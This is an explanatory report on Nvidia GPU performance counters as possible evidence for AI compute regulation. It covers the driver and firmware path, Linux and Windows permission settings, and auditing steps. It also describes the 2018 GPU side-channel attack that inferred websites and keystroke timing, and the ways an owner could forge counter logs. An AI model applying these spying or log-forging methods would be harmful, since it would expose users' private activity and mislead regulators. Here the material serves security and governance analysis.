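# Who controls GPU performance counters: drivers, firmware and the use of readings as regulatory evidence

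## GPU performance counters and the software that stands between them and a reader

A GPU performance counter is a hardware register inside a graphics processing unit (GPU) that counts chosen events, such as clock cycles in which an arithmetic unit was busy or data moved to or from the chip's memory. GPUs began as graphics chips but now do most of the computation behind large AI models, both in training, which sets a model's numerical weights, and in inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia is the largest supplier of GPUs for both, and AMD and Intel build similar counters into their chips.

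A GPU counter reading passes through firmware on the GPU, then a driver, a library and a tool on the host computer before anyone sees it. The owner of the machine controls most of that path. This control hardly matters when owners read their own counters, but it becomes very important once a government or an inspector wants to treat the readings as evidence of what a cluster of GPUs has been doing.

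### What the counters measure

Chip makers include counters so that programmers can find out why a program runs slowly. According to *Profiling*, a chapter in Nvidia's manual for its fleet-monitoring tool, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), the readings suit broad questions: whether the compute engines are active, whether memory is busy, and how much traffic crosses the links between chips. Nvidia advises using DCGM to find an underused GPU, then switching to a developer tool such as Nsight Compute, which can trace the problem to a particular piece of code.

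Three of these readings recur in discussions of AI workloads. A GPU does its arithmetic in many parallel blocks, the streaming multiprocessors (SMs); an A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, has 108. *SM activity* is the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the SMs. If SM number *i* was active for *a*ᵢ out of *T* cycles, and the chip has *N* of them, then

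SM activity = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / (*N* × *T*).

Threads waiting for data count as active, so a high value does not prove that the chip was computing. *Tensor activity* is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores, which perform the matrix multiplications that dominate AI work, were active. *DRAM activity* is the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's main memory, and in practice it peaks at about 0.8.

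Because tensor activity is an average, a reading of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the SMs worked at full capacity for the whole interval, that all of them worked at a fifth of capacity, or that all of them worked at full capacity for a fifth of the time. The reading does not identify the program or instruction responsible, nor does it measure the number of arithmetic operations performed. In a demonstration by Nvidia, an A100 under a test load performed about 253 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second while tensor activity stood at about 0.93. To calculate FLOP per second from tensor activity, an analyst has to know the chip's peak rate and the number format in use, and has to assume how fully each active cycle was used.

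Weak protection against falsified readings is not a defect in GPU performance counters when they are used for tuning. Engineers who falsified the counters on their own machines would only mislead themselves, so the designers had little reason to guard against it. A utility, by contrast, seals its electricity meters because it bills customers from the readings.

### Profiling counters and management telemetry

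GPU readings fall into two groups. The first, *profiling counters*, consists of the detailed, configurable counters that developer tools use, including those for SM, tensor and DRAM activity. Nvidia describes them as "developer-specific features" that give low-level access to the hardware, and since 2019 its driver has by default restricted them to users with administrator rights.

*Management telemetry* is coarser data, such as power draw, temperature, memory in use and a general utilization percentage. Data-center staff need these figures to keep machines cool and spot failures, and an ordinary user can read them without profiling permission. One function in Nvidia's *Device Queries* returns the total energy a GPU has consumed, in millijoules, since the driver was last reloaded. Collecting such readings adds almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training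 With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine of them once a second: utilization of the GPU and of its memory, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection between GPU and host. They found no measurable slowdown in the work being monitored.

WAVE, an earlier monitoring system, read profiling counters through Nsight Compute and added between 1,200 and 5,300 percent to running time. Much of that overhead comes from Nsight Compute itself, a debugging profiler that was not designed to run continuously. DCGM does collect a set of profiling counters continuously, once a second by default, with what Nvidia calls low overhead.

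The name of a library also doesn't show which family a reading belongs to. Management telemetry comes through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), but *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that since October 2022 the library has also offered finer measurements on Hopper and later GPUs. Nvidia's *GPM Enums* lists tensor-core use and memory bandwidth among these measurements, and both are closely related to the profiling counters above.

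### From the circuit to the log file

The *driver* is the software on the host computer that controls the GPU. Its privileged part, the *kernel module*, runs inside the core of the operating system and has direct access to hardware. The rest is ordinary libraries and programs, which must go through the kernel module to reach the GPU. *Firmware* is software that runs on processors inside the GPU, and the vendor supplies and cryptographically signs it. *Administrator rights* ("root" on Linux) allow someone to install software, load kernel modules and change any file on the host.

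A reading on an Nvidia system passes through six layers, starting at the chip:

| Layer | Nvidia example | Who supplies it | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter circuit | Registers on the chip | Nvidia | Nobody, after manufacture |
| GPU firmware | GSP firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Kernel module | nvidia.ko | Nvidia, with source code | The owner |
| User library | NVML, CUPTI | Nvidia | The owner; a tenant, for its own programs |
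| Tool | nvidia-smi, DCGM, Nsight Compute | Nvidia or anyone else | The owner; a tenant, for its own programs |
| Log file | A text file or database | Whoever runs the tool | Anyone with write access, and always the owner |

The GSP in the second row is the GPU System Processor, which is on the GPU. It takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the host's processor, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. GPUs of the Turing generation (2018) and later use the GSP by default. The driver is therefore split between the host and the GPU, as Nvidia's engineers explain in a note reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

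The firmware files sit in an ordinary folder on the host's disk, where an administrator can delete or overwrite them, but running an altered version is much harder. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the process on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A security processor starts from read-only memory and runs a first piece of firmware only if its signature passes a check. That piece then verifies and loads the GSP firmware. Older chips load the GSP firmware through a longer chain, which *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, also in the kernel documentation, describes for the Ampere generation. The owner can still choose the firmware version by choosing the driver release, since the firmware comes with the driver.

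No comparable barrier stops an owner from editing the kernel module's code, compiling it and loading the result. Nvidia describes the module as the component that gives all the others low-level access to the hardware. The company first released an open-source version in May 2022 and, according to its *Kernel Modules*, provides the source code with every driver release. It also publishes instructions for compiling the module. Nvidia GPUs from Blackwell onward work only with the open version.

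Secure Boot, which makes a computer refuse unsigned system software, does not necessarily prevent this. It protects the owner against intruders, and on many Linux machines the owner can enroll their own signing key. The Fedora Project's *Machine Owner Key Enrollment*, which gives instructions for doing so with Nvidia drivers, warns that the system will implicitly trust any later module signed with that key.

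Because the module is open source, anyone, including an outside examiner, can inspect what the published code does with a reading. But the owner of a machine chooses what to load on it, so the machine may be running different code.

Little protects readings from tampering in the software above the kernel module. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes NVML as a programming interface for querying and managing GPUs, and nvidia-smi, the command most administrators use to check their GPUs, is built on it. The equivalent for profiling counters is CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, which Nvidia's *CUPTI User's Guide* (2011) describes as a library for creating profiling tools. Both libraries are files on the host's disk that an administrator can replace. An administrator can alter a log even more easily, with a text editor.

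Signature checks protect the firmware, but the readings that Nvidia's standard tools display leave the GPU through the kernel module. A correct reading from well-protected firmware can therefore still be changed in the kernel module before the tools display it.

### The vendor, the owner, the tenant and the regulator

Four parties have a stake in a reading. The *vendor*, here Nvidia, designs the circuit, writes the firmware and supplies the standard driver. The *owner* is whoever has administrator control of the host computer, whether it bought the hardware or leases it. A *tenant* is a customer who runs programs on the owner's machine without that control. The *regulator* is an outside body that wants to know what the GPUs did, such as a government agency, an auditor working for one, or the inspectorate of a future treaty.

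A company can be an owner in one place and a tenant in another, as when an AI developer has its own data center but also rents capacity elsewhere. Owners can also give others some access to the counters. For example, the cloud company Crusoe offers its users Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, which explains how to open the counters by changing the driver's configuration.

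Rahman and Tajdari study two opponents, who correspond to the tenant and the owner. The first is a cloud tenant who tries to disguise training as another kind of work while the cloud provider watches. The tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, so the provider can trust its own instruments but doesn't know whether a clever program can make training look like something else. The second is a hardware operator who hides training from an external regulator. The operator controls the whole software stack, so the regulator has to question whether the readings are genuine before asking what they show.

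### Why anyone wants counters as evidence

Some AI rules depend on how much computation goes into training a model. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rate in Nvidia's A100 demonstration, a run of that size would keep about 150,000 GPUs running continuously for a month. An outsider checking such a total needs some record of what a very large number of chips did over a long time, and the chips already produce relevant readings.

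Proposed international agreements would require more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues under which states would monitor training above certain thresholds, and restrict or prohibit it, while leaving inference alone. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from inference on hardware that can do either. They would have a physical basis for trying, because the two involve different computations. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which data flows through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore requires roughly three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

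Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on their nine readings and report that it separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine GPU models. This is good evidence that even coarse telemetry contains the information a regulator would want, at least on workloads like the ones they ran. They acknowledge that it does not show an owner would hand over true telemetry. Their result assumes protections for the path between counter and regulator. Without them, they write, an adversary with software privilege "simply returns forged values".

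Suppose the owner of a cluster of 1,000 GPUs reports that it ran only inference last month and gives the regulator its counter logs as evidence. At one sample per GPU per second, thirty days of logs contain about 2.6 billion rows. The regulator runs a classifier over them and finds nothing that resembles training. To rely on that result, the regulator needs to know who could have changed the rows.

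Nvidia could in principle have falsified the readings by shipping firmware that miscounts, though it would have had to deceive its other customers too or single this one out. A tenant could have shaped its programs to look innocent, but it could not have edited a log on the owner's side without breaking into the host. The owner had many more opportunities. It could have rewritten the file afterward or run a tool that scaled the numbers down. It could have loaded a modified kernel module, which would have made even an unmodified tool record false values. It could also have handed over unaltered logs from some other month, or from the 900 GPUs that really were doing inference. Ordinary counter logs are rows of figures with no signature from the GPU, so the regulator would receive much the same kind of file in any of these cases as it would if the owner had told the truth.

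## Getting permission to read counters: the 2018 side-channel attack and Nvidia's 2019 restriction

A tool can log a profiling counter only if the driver accepts its request. Until early 2019, Nvidia's driver accepted these requests from any program on the machine. Nvidia then restricted access to administrators by default, after security researchers showed that one program could use the counters to spy on another on the same GPU.

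*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018), presented at a computer-security conference in Toronto that October, described the attack. The attack exploited a *side channel*, a measurable by-product of a computation that reveals something about its data or structure. Similarly, a passer-by can tell when people are home by watching their lights go on and off, without seeing inside.

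### How the spy program used its own counters

The spy program ran with an ordinary user's rights, and information leaked to it because it competed with its victim for shared parts of the chip. It never accessed the victim's data, and it could not read the victim's counters because the GPU gave each program only the counters for its own work.

One shared part of the GPU is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The spy fills some of the cache and then reads the same data repeatedly. As long as nothing else uses the cache, the spy's count of *cache misses* (reads that have to go to slower memory) stays low. When the victim loads its own data, it pushes out some of the spy's data, so the spy's next reads miss and its own miss counter rises. A series of readings therefore shows when and how heavily the victim used the cache. Competition for main memory and for the arithmetic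 units affects other counters in the same way.

The attack requires both programs to be on the GPU at once, or at least to take quick turns. The researchers found that two programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing, could run simultaneously and even share a streaming multiprocessor. They can do this through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets separate programs share one GPU.

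A CUDA program and a graphics program could not run at the same time, so drawing on the screen froze until the CUDA routine finished. The researchers therefore split the CUDA spy program into many short routines, which alternated with the browser's drawing as often as once per frame. The spy program read its counters after each routine.

"Rendered Insecure" confirmed the leaks on three generations of Nvidia GPU but reported results for only one card, the GeForce GTX 745, tested with Chrome on Linux.

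The spy program could read performance counters, query how much GPU memory was free, or time its own operations and look for delays. The most intrusive experiment, on password entry, used the free-memory query, which Nvidia's later restriction on counters did not cover.

### What the experiments revealed

| Target | What the spy read | What the researchers inferred | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
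| Web browser | Performance counters | Which of 200 front pages the user had opened | 93.0% precision |
| Neural network | Performance counters | Size of the input layer | 88.6% precision |
| Web browser | Free GPU memory | Which of 200 front pages the user had opened | 90.4% precision |
| Facebook and Bank of America websites | Free GPU memory | What the user did on the site, such as signing in | 94.8% precision |
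| Facebook password box | Free GPU memory | Time between key presses | Typical error of about 6 milliseconds |

*Precision* here means how often the classifier was right when it named a given website. If it attributed ten visits to Amazon and nine were to Amazon, its precision for Amazon was 90 percent.

In the counter-based website experiment, the spy program continually read data through the GPU's texture caches, which hold images the GPU draws on screen. Websites differ in their images and layouts, so they affect these caches and the GPU's memory traffic differently. The researchers loaded the front pages of 200 popular websites ten times each. For each half of a visit, they summarized each counter's readings with statistics such as the average, slope and asymmetry. They fed the 22 most informative statistics into a classifier. Reads from the GPU's main memory and misses in its largest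 cache were among the most useful.

A random guess among 200 sites would be right 0.5 percent of the time, so 93 percent is a very strong result. Accuracy was still about 91 percent when Chrome ran with its default settings. Websites therefore leave distinct traces in the counters. But every test visit was to a front page the classifier had trained on. An ordinary user opens many other pages, which a spy would have to recognize as unfamiliar, so the success rate would probably be lower.

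The neural-network experiment imitated two customers sharing a GPU in a cloud. The victim ran back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, using a program from a public benchmark. The researchers varied the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded the spy's counters across 100 of its routines, taking ten samples for each size.

The experiment recovered only the size of one layer, though Naghibijouybari and colleagues present this as recovering the network's internal structure. It didn't reveal the number of layers or any of the weights, which a competitor would want far more. The result is still mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to use counters as evidence, because counters that covered only the attacking program's own work, read without special access, revealed something about another program's neural network. An inspector with access to counters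 for the whole GPU would have much more information.

In the keystroke experiment, the spy program monitored how much GPU memory was free. While Facebook's sign-in page waited for input, Chrome redrew the password box about every 600 milliseconds, presumably because of the blinking cursor. It also redrew the box immediately whenever the user typed a character. Each redraw used 1,024 kilobytes of GPU memory, less than the larger boxes on the sign-up page needed. The spy program could therefore identify which box was in use by the amount of memory used, and detect a keystroke when a redraw came early.

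The researchers compared 250 of these timings with the true ones, which they obtained by modifying the browser, and found an average error below 0.1 percent. They did not reconstruct any passwords. Earlier work by others had shown that the time between key presses carries some information about which keys a person pressed, and the researchers argued that their measurements were precise enough for that kind of analysis.

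### Limiting the readings or limiting the readers

Naghibijouybari and colleagues proposed making the counters and the memory query less informative, by limiting how often a program could use them or by rounding the values they return. They considered blocking ordinary programs from using either, but rejected this because legitimate programs use both to tune their performance.

They tested rate limiting and rounding on the memory query, using 50 websites and retraining the classifier each time so that the attacker could adapt. Without limits, the spy could query about 16,000 times per second. Even under a strict rate limit, the classifier reached about 40 percent precision. Rounding was more effective, reducing precision to about 7 percent when the query reported memory in steps of 8,192 kilobytes. Combining steps of 4,096 kilobytes with a rate limit reduced it to almost 4 percent, compared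 with 2 percent for a random guess.

The researchers also built a *covert channel*, which lets two cooperating programs pass messages they are not supposed to exchange. One program allocated memory to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0, while the other monitored the amount of free memory. The channel carried about 4,000 bits per second when the receiver could query free memory without limits, and 2 bits per second when it could query only twice a second. The researchers expected similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test this.

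Nvidia limited who could request the readings but left the readings themselves unchanged. This suits developers, because heavy rounding could hide the details they need to find slow code. Administrators get every counter at full precision, while ordinary users get none by default.

The researchers' approach might have done little harm to long-term records of computing activity. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for detecting training used one reading per second, thousands of times slower than the spy's queries. A rounding step of 8,192 kilobytes is about one ten-thousandth of the memory on an 80-gigabyte A100. If a similar compromise had worked for the counters, any customer could have kept a coarse record of its own activity without asking the machine's owner.

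### Disclosure and two severity scores

The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia before publishing. They wrote in the paper that they expected a patch that would let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. They also sent a draft to the security teams at AMD and Intel.

Nvidia responded publicly on November 9, 2018, describing the matter as a security issue in its graphics driver and reporting that it had worked closely with the researchers (NVIDIA, 2018). The flaw received the identifier CVE-2018-6260 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog of security flaws. On November 13, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added the flaw to the US National Vulnerability Database, which it runs (NIST, *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, 2018).

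Nvidia and the database disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2019) gives it a score of 2.2 out of 10. The database's score is 5.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018). Both scores come from version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number. Nvidia's bulletin and Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) list the answers behind the two scores, and three of them differ:

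| Question | Nvidia | US database |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult is the attack? | High complexity | Low complexity |
| Does a user have to do something for it to work? | Yes | No |
| How much confidential information could leak? | Low | High |

For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for ease of attack and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

Nvidia: 1.412 + 0.765 = 2.177, which becomes 2.2

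US database: 3.595 + 1.835 = 5.430, which becomes 5.5

About two-thirds of the gap therefore comes from the question about confidential information. Nvidia's answer seems to fit the experiments better, since the counters revealed only which website a person had opened and the size of one layer. Timing someone's password entry is a more serious intrusion, but that experiment did not use the counters. Nvidia also reasonably rated the attack as difficult, because the spy has to share a GPU with the victim and needs a classifier trained in advance.

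Nvidia cautions in the bulletin that its score is based on an average of the risk across many different systems. A cloud provider that runs unrelated customers' programs on the same GPU faces a greater risk than someone with a gaming PC.

### When the restriction became the default

Nvidia published the bulletin on February 22, 2019. It covered eight flaws, and the counter flaw had the lowest severity score. The other seven affected only Windows and scored between 6.5 and 8.8. For the counter flaw, the bulletin listed 418.43 as the corrected Linux driver for most cards and 419.17 as the Windows one, with other version numbers for older branches and some data-center products.

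After installing the corrected driver, administrators still had to change a setting to restrict access to the counters. Nvidia stated in the bulletin that "more action is required" for CVE-2018-6260 and referred them to the instructions. The release notes for 419.17, reproduced in the forum thread *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, also called for additional steps to keep non-administrators out. Nvidia announced the new Windows controls with a driver for professional cards that contained the same security updates. PC Perspective's *GeForce Driver Updates Contain Security Fixes* (2019) includes the remark "I don't know why it's set to the insecure variant by default".

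Administrators could easily have missed the extra step. On February 26 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2019) encouraged them to review Nvidia's bulletin and apply the necessary updates, because attackers could use some of the flaws to run commands or gain extra privileges. Installing the drivers alone would have fixed those flaws but left the counters open.

Nvidia's help page for developers seems to contradict the bulletin. On that page, Nvidia tells users who get a permission error that "a recent NVIDIA driver installation" may have disabled their access, and gives 419.17 and 418.43 as the first affected versions. The release notes resolve the conflict, because they show that Nvidia introduced the setting in stages:

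| Driver | What changed |
|---|---|
| Linux 410.93 | Administrators could choose to restrict the counters |
| Linux 418.43 and Windows 419.17 | Nvidia listed these as the corrected versions, but the counters stayed open until an administrator acted |
| Linux 418.56 | The driver restricted the counters by default |
| Windows 419.67 for Quadro workstation cards | The default setting changed |
| GeForce 430.64 for Windows | The driver shut out non-administrators, and administrators could let them back in |

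On Linux, Nvidia's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 410.93 [long-lived branch release]* introduced the setting as an option before the bulletin appeared. Nvidia's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 418.56 [long-lived branch release]* then made restriction the default and included instructions for restoring the "previous more permissive behavior" of 418.43.

The evidence for Windows is slightly less direct, because Nvidia noted that it had changed the default on the counter settings page but did not say in which direction. Softpedia's *The release fixes Warp and Blend system hangs and crashes*, dated March 21, 2019, connects this change to version 419.67. Since 419.17 left the counters open and Nvidia's current help pages describe them as restricted, the change was almost certainly from open to restricted. gHacks' *Nvidia GeForce Driver 430.64 fixes high load issue and security issues*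 describes the restriction as part of that later GeForce release.

The drivers that Nvidia first listed as corrected therefore left access to the counters open by default, and the next releases for Linux and for Quadro cards on Windows restricted it. For these branches, the version numbers on the developer page refer to the first drivers that let an administrator turn the restriction on, not the first to restrict access by default.

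The new controls had some early problems. In driver version 425.25 for data-center cards on Windows, a control panel bug stopped administrators from restoring access to the counters. Nvidia suggested several workarounds, including going back to version 418.96.

The restriction also affected more than developer tools. Nvidia's *Version 418.197.02(Linux)/427.33(Windows)* (2021) notes that reading the use of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, with the nvidia-smi command required administrator rights. Ordinary users could generally read management telemetry, but NVLink use was an exception because it depended on the restricted counters.

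### Permission on Linux today

The original Linux setting is `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers`, which Nvidia's kernel module reads when it loads. A value of 1 reserves the counters for administrators, and 0 opens them to every user. Nvidia writes in *Chapter 9. Known Issues* of its Linux driver manual that an administrator "can accept the security risk" and open the counters for developers.

To open the counters permanently, the administrator adds one line to a configuration file in `/etc/modprobe.d`:

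`options nvidia NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers=0`

The change may take effect only after a restart. On some systems the administrator also has to rebuild the startup image from which Linux boots, because it can contain an older copy of the configuration. For a temporary change, the administrator can stop all programs using the GPU, unload the Nvidia modules and load them again with the other value.

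Linux can also give a program only some of an administrator's powers, which it divides into units called *capabilities*. One of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers a very wide range of administrative tasks and has always been enough to read Nvidia's restricted counters. Since driver version R565, the narrower CAP_PERFMON, meant for performance monitoring, has also been enough. Except in a suitably configured container, CAP_PERFMON does not work in secure-execution mode, a protected mode that Linux uses when a program gains extra privileges as it starts.

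The reasoning behind CAP_PERFMON resembles Nvidia's. According to *Perf events and tool security* in the Linux kernel documentation, some kinds of performance monitoring can capture sensitive data from a running process, so the operating system has to control who may use them.

Many AI programs run in *containers*, packages that have their own files and settings but share the host's operating-system kernel. Administrator rights inside a container are not enough to read the counters. A host administrator must either open access to the counters on the host or start the container with the option `--cap-add=SYS_ADMIN`. That option gives the container much broader powers than profiling requires, so it is a poor choice on a machine that several customers share.

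### The finer permissions in R610

Driver version R610 introduced a more selective system. Nvidia calls these permissions capabilities too, although they are separate from the Linux capabilities. There are three:

| Nvidia capability | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `profiler-context` | Profiling within a single GPU context, the workspace that holds a program's data and tasks |
| `profiler-device` | The same, and also profiling across the whole GPU |
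| `trace-device` | Recording a trace of hardware events across the whole GPU |

Each capability corresponds to a special file on the host, and the driver grants the capability to any user who can read that file. An administrator can therefore use ordinary file permissions to give access to one person, a group or everybody. The capability applies to the whole system, so an administrator can't limit it to a single GPU. But it doesn't give users access to any GPU they couldn't already use.

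An administrator who gives `profiler-context` to customers sharing a GPU may be restoring much of the access that made the 2018 attack possible. `profiler-context` does not give a user device-wide readings, but the spy in that attack also saw only the counters for its own work, and these were enough because the victim's activity affected them. `profiler-device` reveals even more because it covers the whole chip.

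The older setting still applies alongside the new permissions. If its value is 0, every user has full access and the three capabilities make no difference. If its value is 1, ordinary users have access only through a capability. Nvidia plans to remove the older setting in a future release. Users with CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_PERFMON will keep unrestricted access.

### Windows, virtual machines and embedded boards

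On Windows, an administrator uses a settings page to choose who can read the counters. Nvidia's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* describes two options, administrators only or all users, and Nvidia's *Manage GPU Performance Counters* confirms that the first is the default. Nvidia is moving the page from the Nvidia Control Panel to the newer Nvidia App and has deprecated the old version as of R610.

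Cloud providers may also divide a GPU among several virtual machines. The same flaw affected Nvidia's software for this, and Nvidia's *GRID Software v4.8* includes a section on restricting the counters. In its 2019 bulletin, Nvidia directed administrators to the instructions for their hypervisor, the program on the host that runs the virtual machines. On Nvidia's embedded boards, used in robots and cars, the developer has to enable profiling in the board's hardware description, install the new description and then run the profiling tool as an administrator.

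### How an auditor can check the setting

On a Linux machine, the file `/proc/driver/nvidia/params` lists the settings that the kernel module is currently using. Its `RmProfilingAdminOnly` entry shows the value of the older setting. The configuration file in `/etc/modprobe.d` is less reliable, because an administrator may have edited it without restarting the machine.

On drivers before R610, an `RmProfilingAdminOnly` value of 1 meant that only administrators and users with the relevant Linux capabilities could read the counters. On R610 and later drivers it no longer does, because the setting does not account for the three Nvidia capabilities.

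Suppose an administrator leaves the older setting at 1 and gives an employee the `profiler-device` capability. The employee can then profile every GPU that their account can use. An auditor who finds `RmProfilingAdminOnly: 1` in the parameters file and reports that only administrators have access would be wrong. A value of 0 still means that everyone has access, but the auditor needs more than a value of 1 to establish who does.

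For a complete check on R610 or later, the auditor has to do the following:

1. Read `RmProfilingAdminOnly`. If it is 0, the counters are open to all users.
2. If it is 1, look up the number of each capability's special file in `/proc/driver/nvidia-caps/sys-minors`. In Nvidia's example, `profiler-device` has the number 4324.
3. List the permissions on the matching file, here `/dev/nvidia-caps/nvidia-cap4324`, to see whether a group or all users can read it.
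4. Run `getfacl` on the same file to find any permissions for named users such as userA.
5. If a group has access, find out who belongs to it.
6. Look for programs and containers that have CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_PERFMON.

The auditor then has to repeat the steps for the other two capabilities. The result also holds only at the time of the check, since an administrator can change a file's permissions with one command. The permissions can also change by accident. Programs such as nvidia-smi automatically start a helper that creates the special files, and this helper can reset their permissions unless the administrator has configured the driver not to change them.

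All of these checks are reliable only if no one has tampered with the operating system. The kernel module produces the parameters file, so an owner who loads a modified module could make the file show any value.

### Whom the restriction protects

The restriction stops a tenant with no special permissions from running the 2018 counter-based attacks on a machine with the default setting, as Nvidia intended. Other side channels remain, including the query for free memory. *Veiled Pathways* later found more channels that need no administrator rights, including some on GPUs shared through MPS. Its attacks also got past Multi-Instance GPU, Nvidia's system for physically dividing a server GPU among users.

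Naghibijouybari and colleagues had noted that Android programs could read GPU counters but left phones for later work. Yang, Chen and colleagues demonstrated an attack on phones in *Eavesdropping User Credentials via GPU Side Channels on Smartphones* (2022). Their app read the counters of Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs without any special privileges. When someone taps a key on the on-screen keyboard, the phone briefly draws an enlarged copy of the character, and each character changed the counters in a recognizable way. The app correctly inferred more than 80 percent of the usernames and passwords that people entered, whereas the 2018 experiment had measured only the timing of keystrokes.

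Yang and colleagues proposed either restricting access to the counters or disguising their values, much the same choice that Nvidia had faced. But most Android phone owners do not have administrator rights on their phones, so if the maker blocks ordinary apps from reading the counters, the owners cannot read them either. A server's owner is its administrator and, despite Nvidia's restriction, can read every counter, decide who else may do so and reverse that decision later.

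The restriction can make independent evidence harder to obtain. If an AI company rents GPUs from a cloud provider, and the provider falsely tells a regulator that the machines were idle, the company's own counter records could contradict that false claim. By default, though, a tenant without administrator rights can't collect profiling counters even for its own programs. Customers who administer the system inside a rented virtual machine are better placed. Kambli's guide for Crusoe's customers, for instance, assumes that the reader has administrator rights. When an AI company runs its models on its own hardware and has no tenants, there is no second record to compare with its own.

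An inspector has the same access as any other user without administrator rights. With R610, the owner could give the inspector an account with the `profiler-device` capability, which would allow readings across a whole GPU without control of the rest of the machine. This would be a practical way to arrange access under an inspection agreement, but the inspector's requests would still go through the owner's driver, and the owner could withdraw the permission at any time.

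## Programming and reading a counter: what the driver and firmware do at each step

A program with permission to use the profiling counters must set them up before they count anything useful. The counting circuitry, named the hardware performance monitor (HWPM) in Nvidia's driver, can track many different events inside the chip, but only a limited number at once. For each reading, a tool opens a profiling session, reserves the HWPM, chooses the events, keeps the chip's clocks steady, collects the numbers and converts them into a named measurement.

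Most of these steps are visible in the published source code of Nvidia's kernel module. The details below come mainly from versions dated up to 2023, so current drivers may differ in places. Nvidia also ships a proprietary version of the module, but it says the two share the same underlying source, so the published code is a reasonable guide to both.

### How the host and the GSP divide the work

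The core of the driver is the resource manager (RM). When the GSP is in use, the RM is split between the kernel module on the host and the firmware, and the two parts exchange messages through queues. When a tool's request requires the firmware, the host part puts a command in a queue and alerts the GSP. An allocation message creates an object in the firmware, and a control message runs a command on an existing object.

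Nvidia's comment on error handling describes how the firmware and the host part of the driver divide tasks. If a program's work on the GPU fails, the firmware shuts that work down, while the host part notifies the affected programs and deals with the operating system. Counter commands seem to follow the same pattern, with the firmware handling the hardware and the host part handling the tools.

An administrator can check whether a GPU is using GSP firmware by running `nvidia-smi -q`, which shows a firmware version if it is and "N/A" if it isn't. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* also describes a module setting, `NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware=0`, that turns the firmware off and leaves its tasks to the host. The setting has no effect on the open-source module, which depends on the GSP, so it doesn't work on Blackwell GPUs, which require that module.

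### Opening a session and reserving the counters

A tool first requests that the kernel module create a *profiler object*, which represents the tool's profiling session. The host part then checks the tool's permissions and records the result in a structure that Nvidia defines in a header file. The structure holds three yes-or-no values, which cover memory profiling, administrator profiling and, apparently, device profiling.

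The same header contains a command called `InternalPermissionsInit`. Its name suggests that the host part sends the results of these checks to the firmware. If so, the firmware depends on the host to determine whether the tool has permission.

The tool then reserves the HWPM, because two tools that configured the same counters at once would ruin each other's readings. A reservation covers either the whole GPU or a single context. Nvidia sets out the rules in the header for an older version of the command:

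| What another tool already holds | Request for the whole GPU | Request for context A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The whole GPU | Fails | Fails |
| Context A | Fails | Fails |
| Context B only | Fails | Succeeds |

A tool whose request succeeds is guaranteed to keep the counters until it releases them. Any request that fails returns the error `NV_ERR_STATE_IN_USE`. One customer profiling a single program is therefore enough to block an inspector who wants readings for the whole chip.

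The newer interface divides the hardware more finely, with separate reservations for the counters inside the SMs and for the *PC sampler*, which periodically records the instruction each group of threads has reached. After making its reservations, the tool sends another command to bind them to its session.

Several of these commands appear in the header twice, once under an ordinary name and once with "Internal" added. Judging by the names, the host part probably receives the ordinary command from the tool and passes the internal one to the firmware. This fits the way the rest of the driver works.

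### Which registers a program may touch

The tool configures the counters by changing registers on the GPU. It does not write to them itself. Instead it gives the driver a list of *register operations*, each containing an address, an instruction to read or write, a value and a mask. The mask marks the bits that a write should replace:

new contents = (old contents AND NOT mask) OR value

With a mask, the tool can change one setting in a register and leave the settings in the neighboring bits alone.

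The driver keeps a map of which registers user programs may access. The map has one bit for each 32-bit register, set to 1 if access is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. Each register occupies four bytes, so the register at byte address 4,000 corresponds to bit 1,000.

Nvidia's code builds the map when the driver starts:

1. The host part requests the map from the hardware-facing part of the RM, which on a GPU with a GSP is the firmware. It receives a compressed map and a list of the address ranges that belong to profiling.
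2. It decompresses the map and makes a copy, which the code calls the unrestricted map.
3. If the administrator-only restriction is on, it sets the bits for the profiling ranges to 0 in the map for ordinary users. The unrestricted map keeps them, presumably for users with profiling permission.

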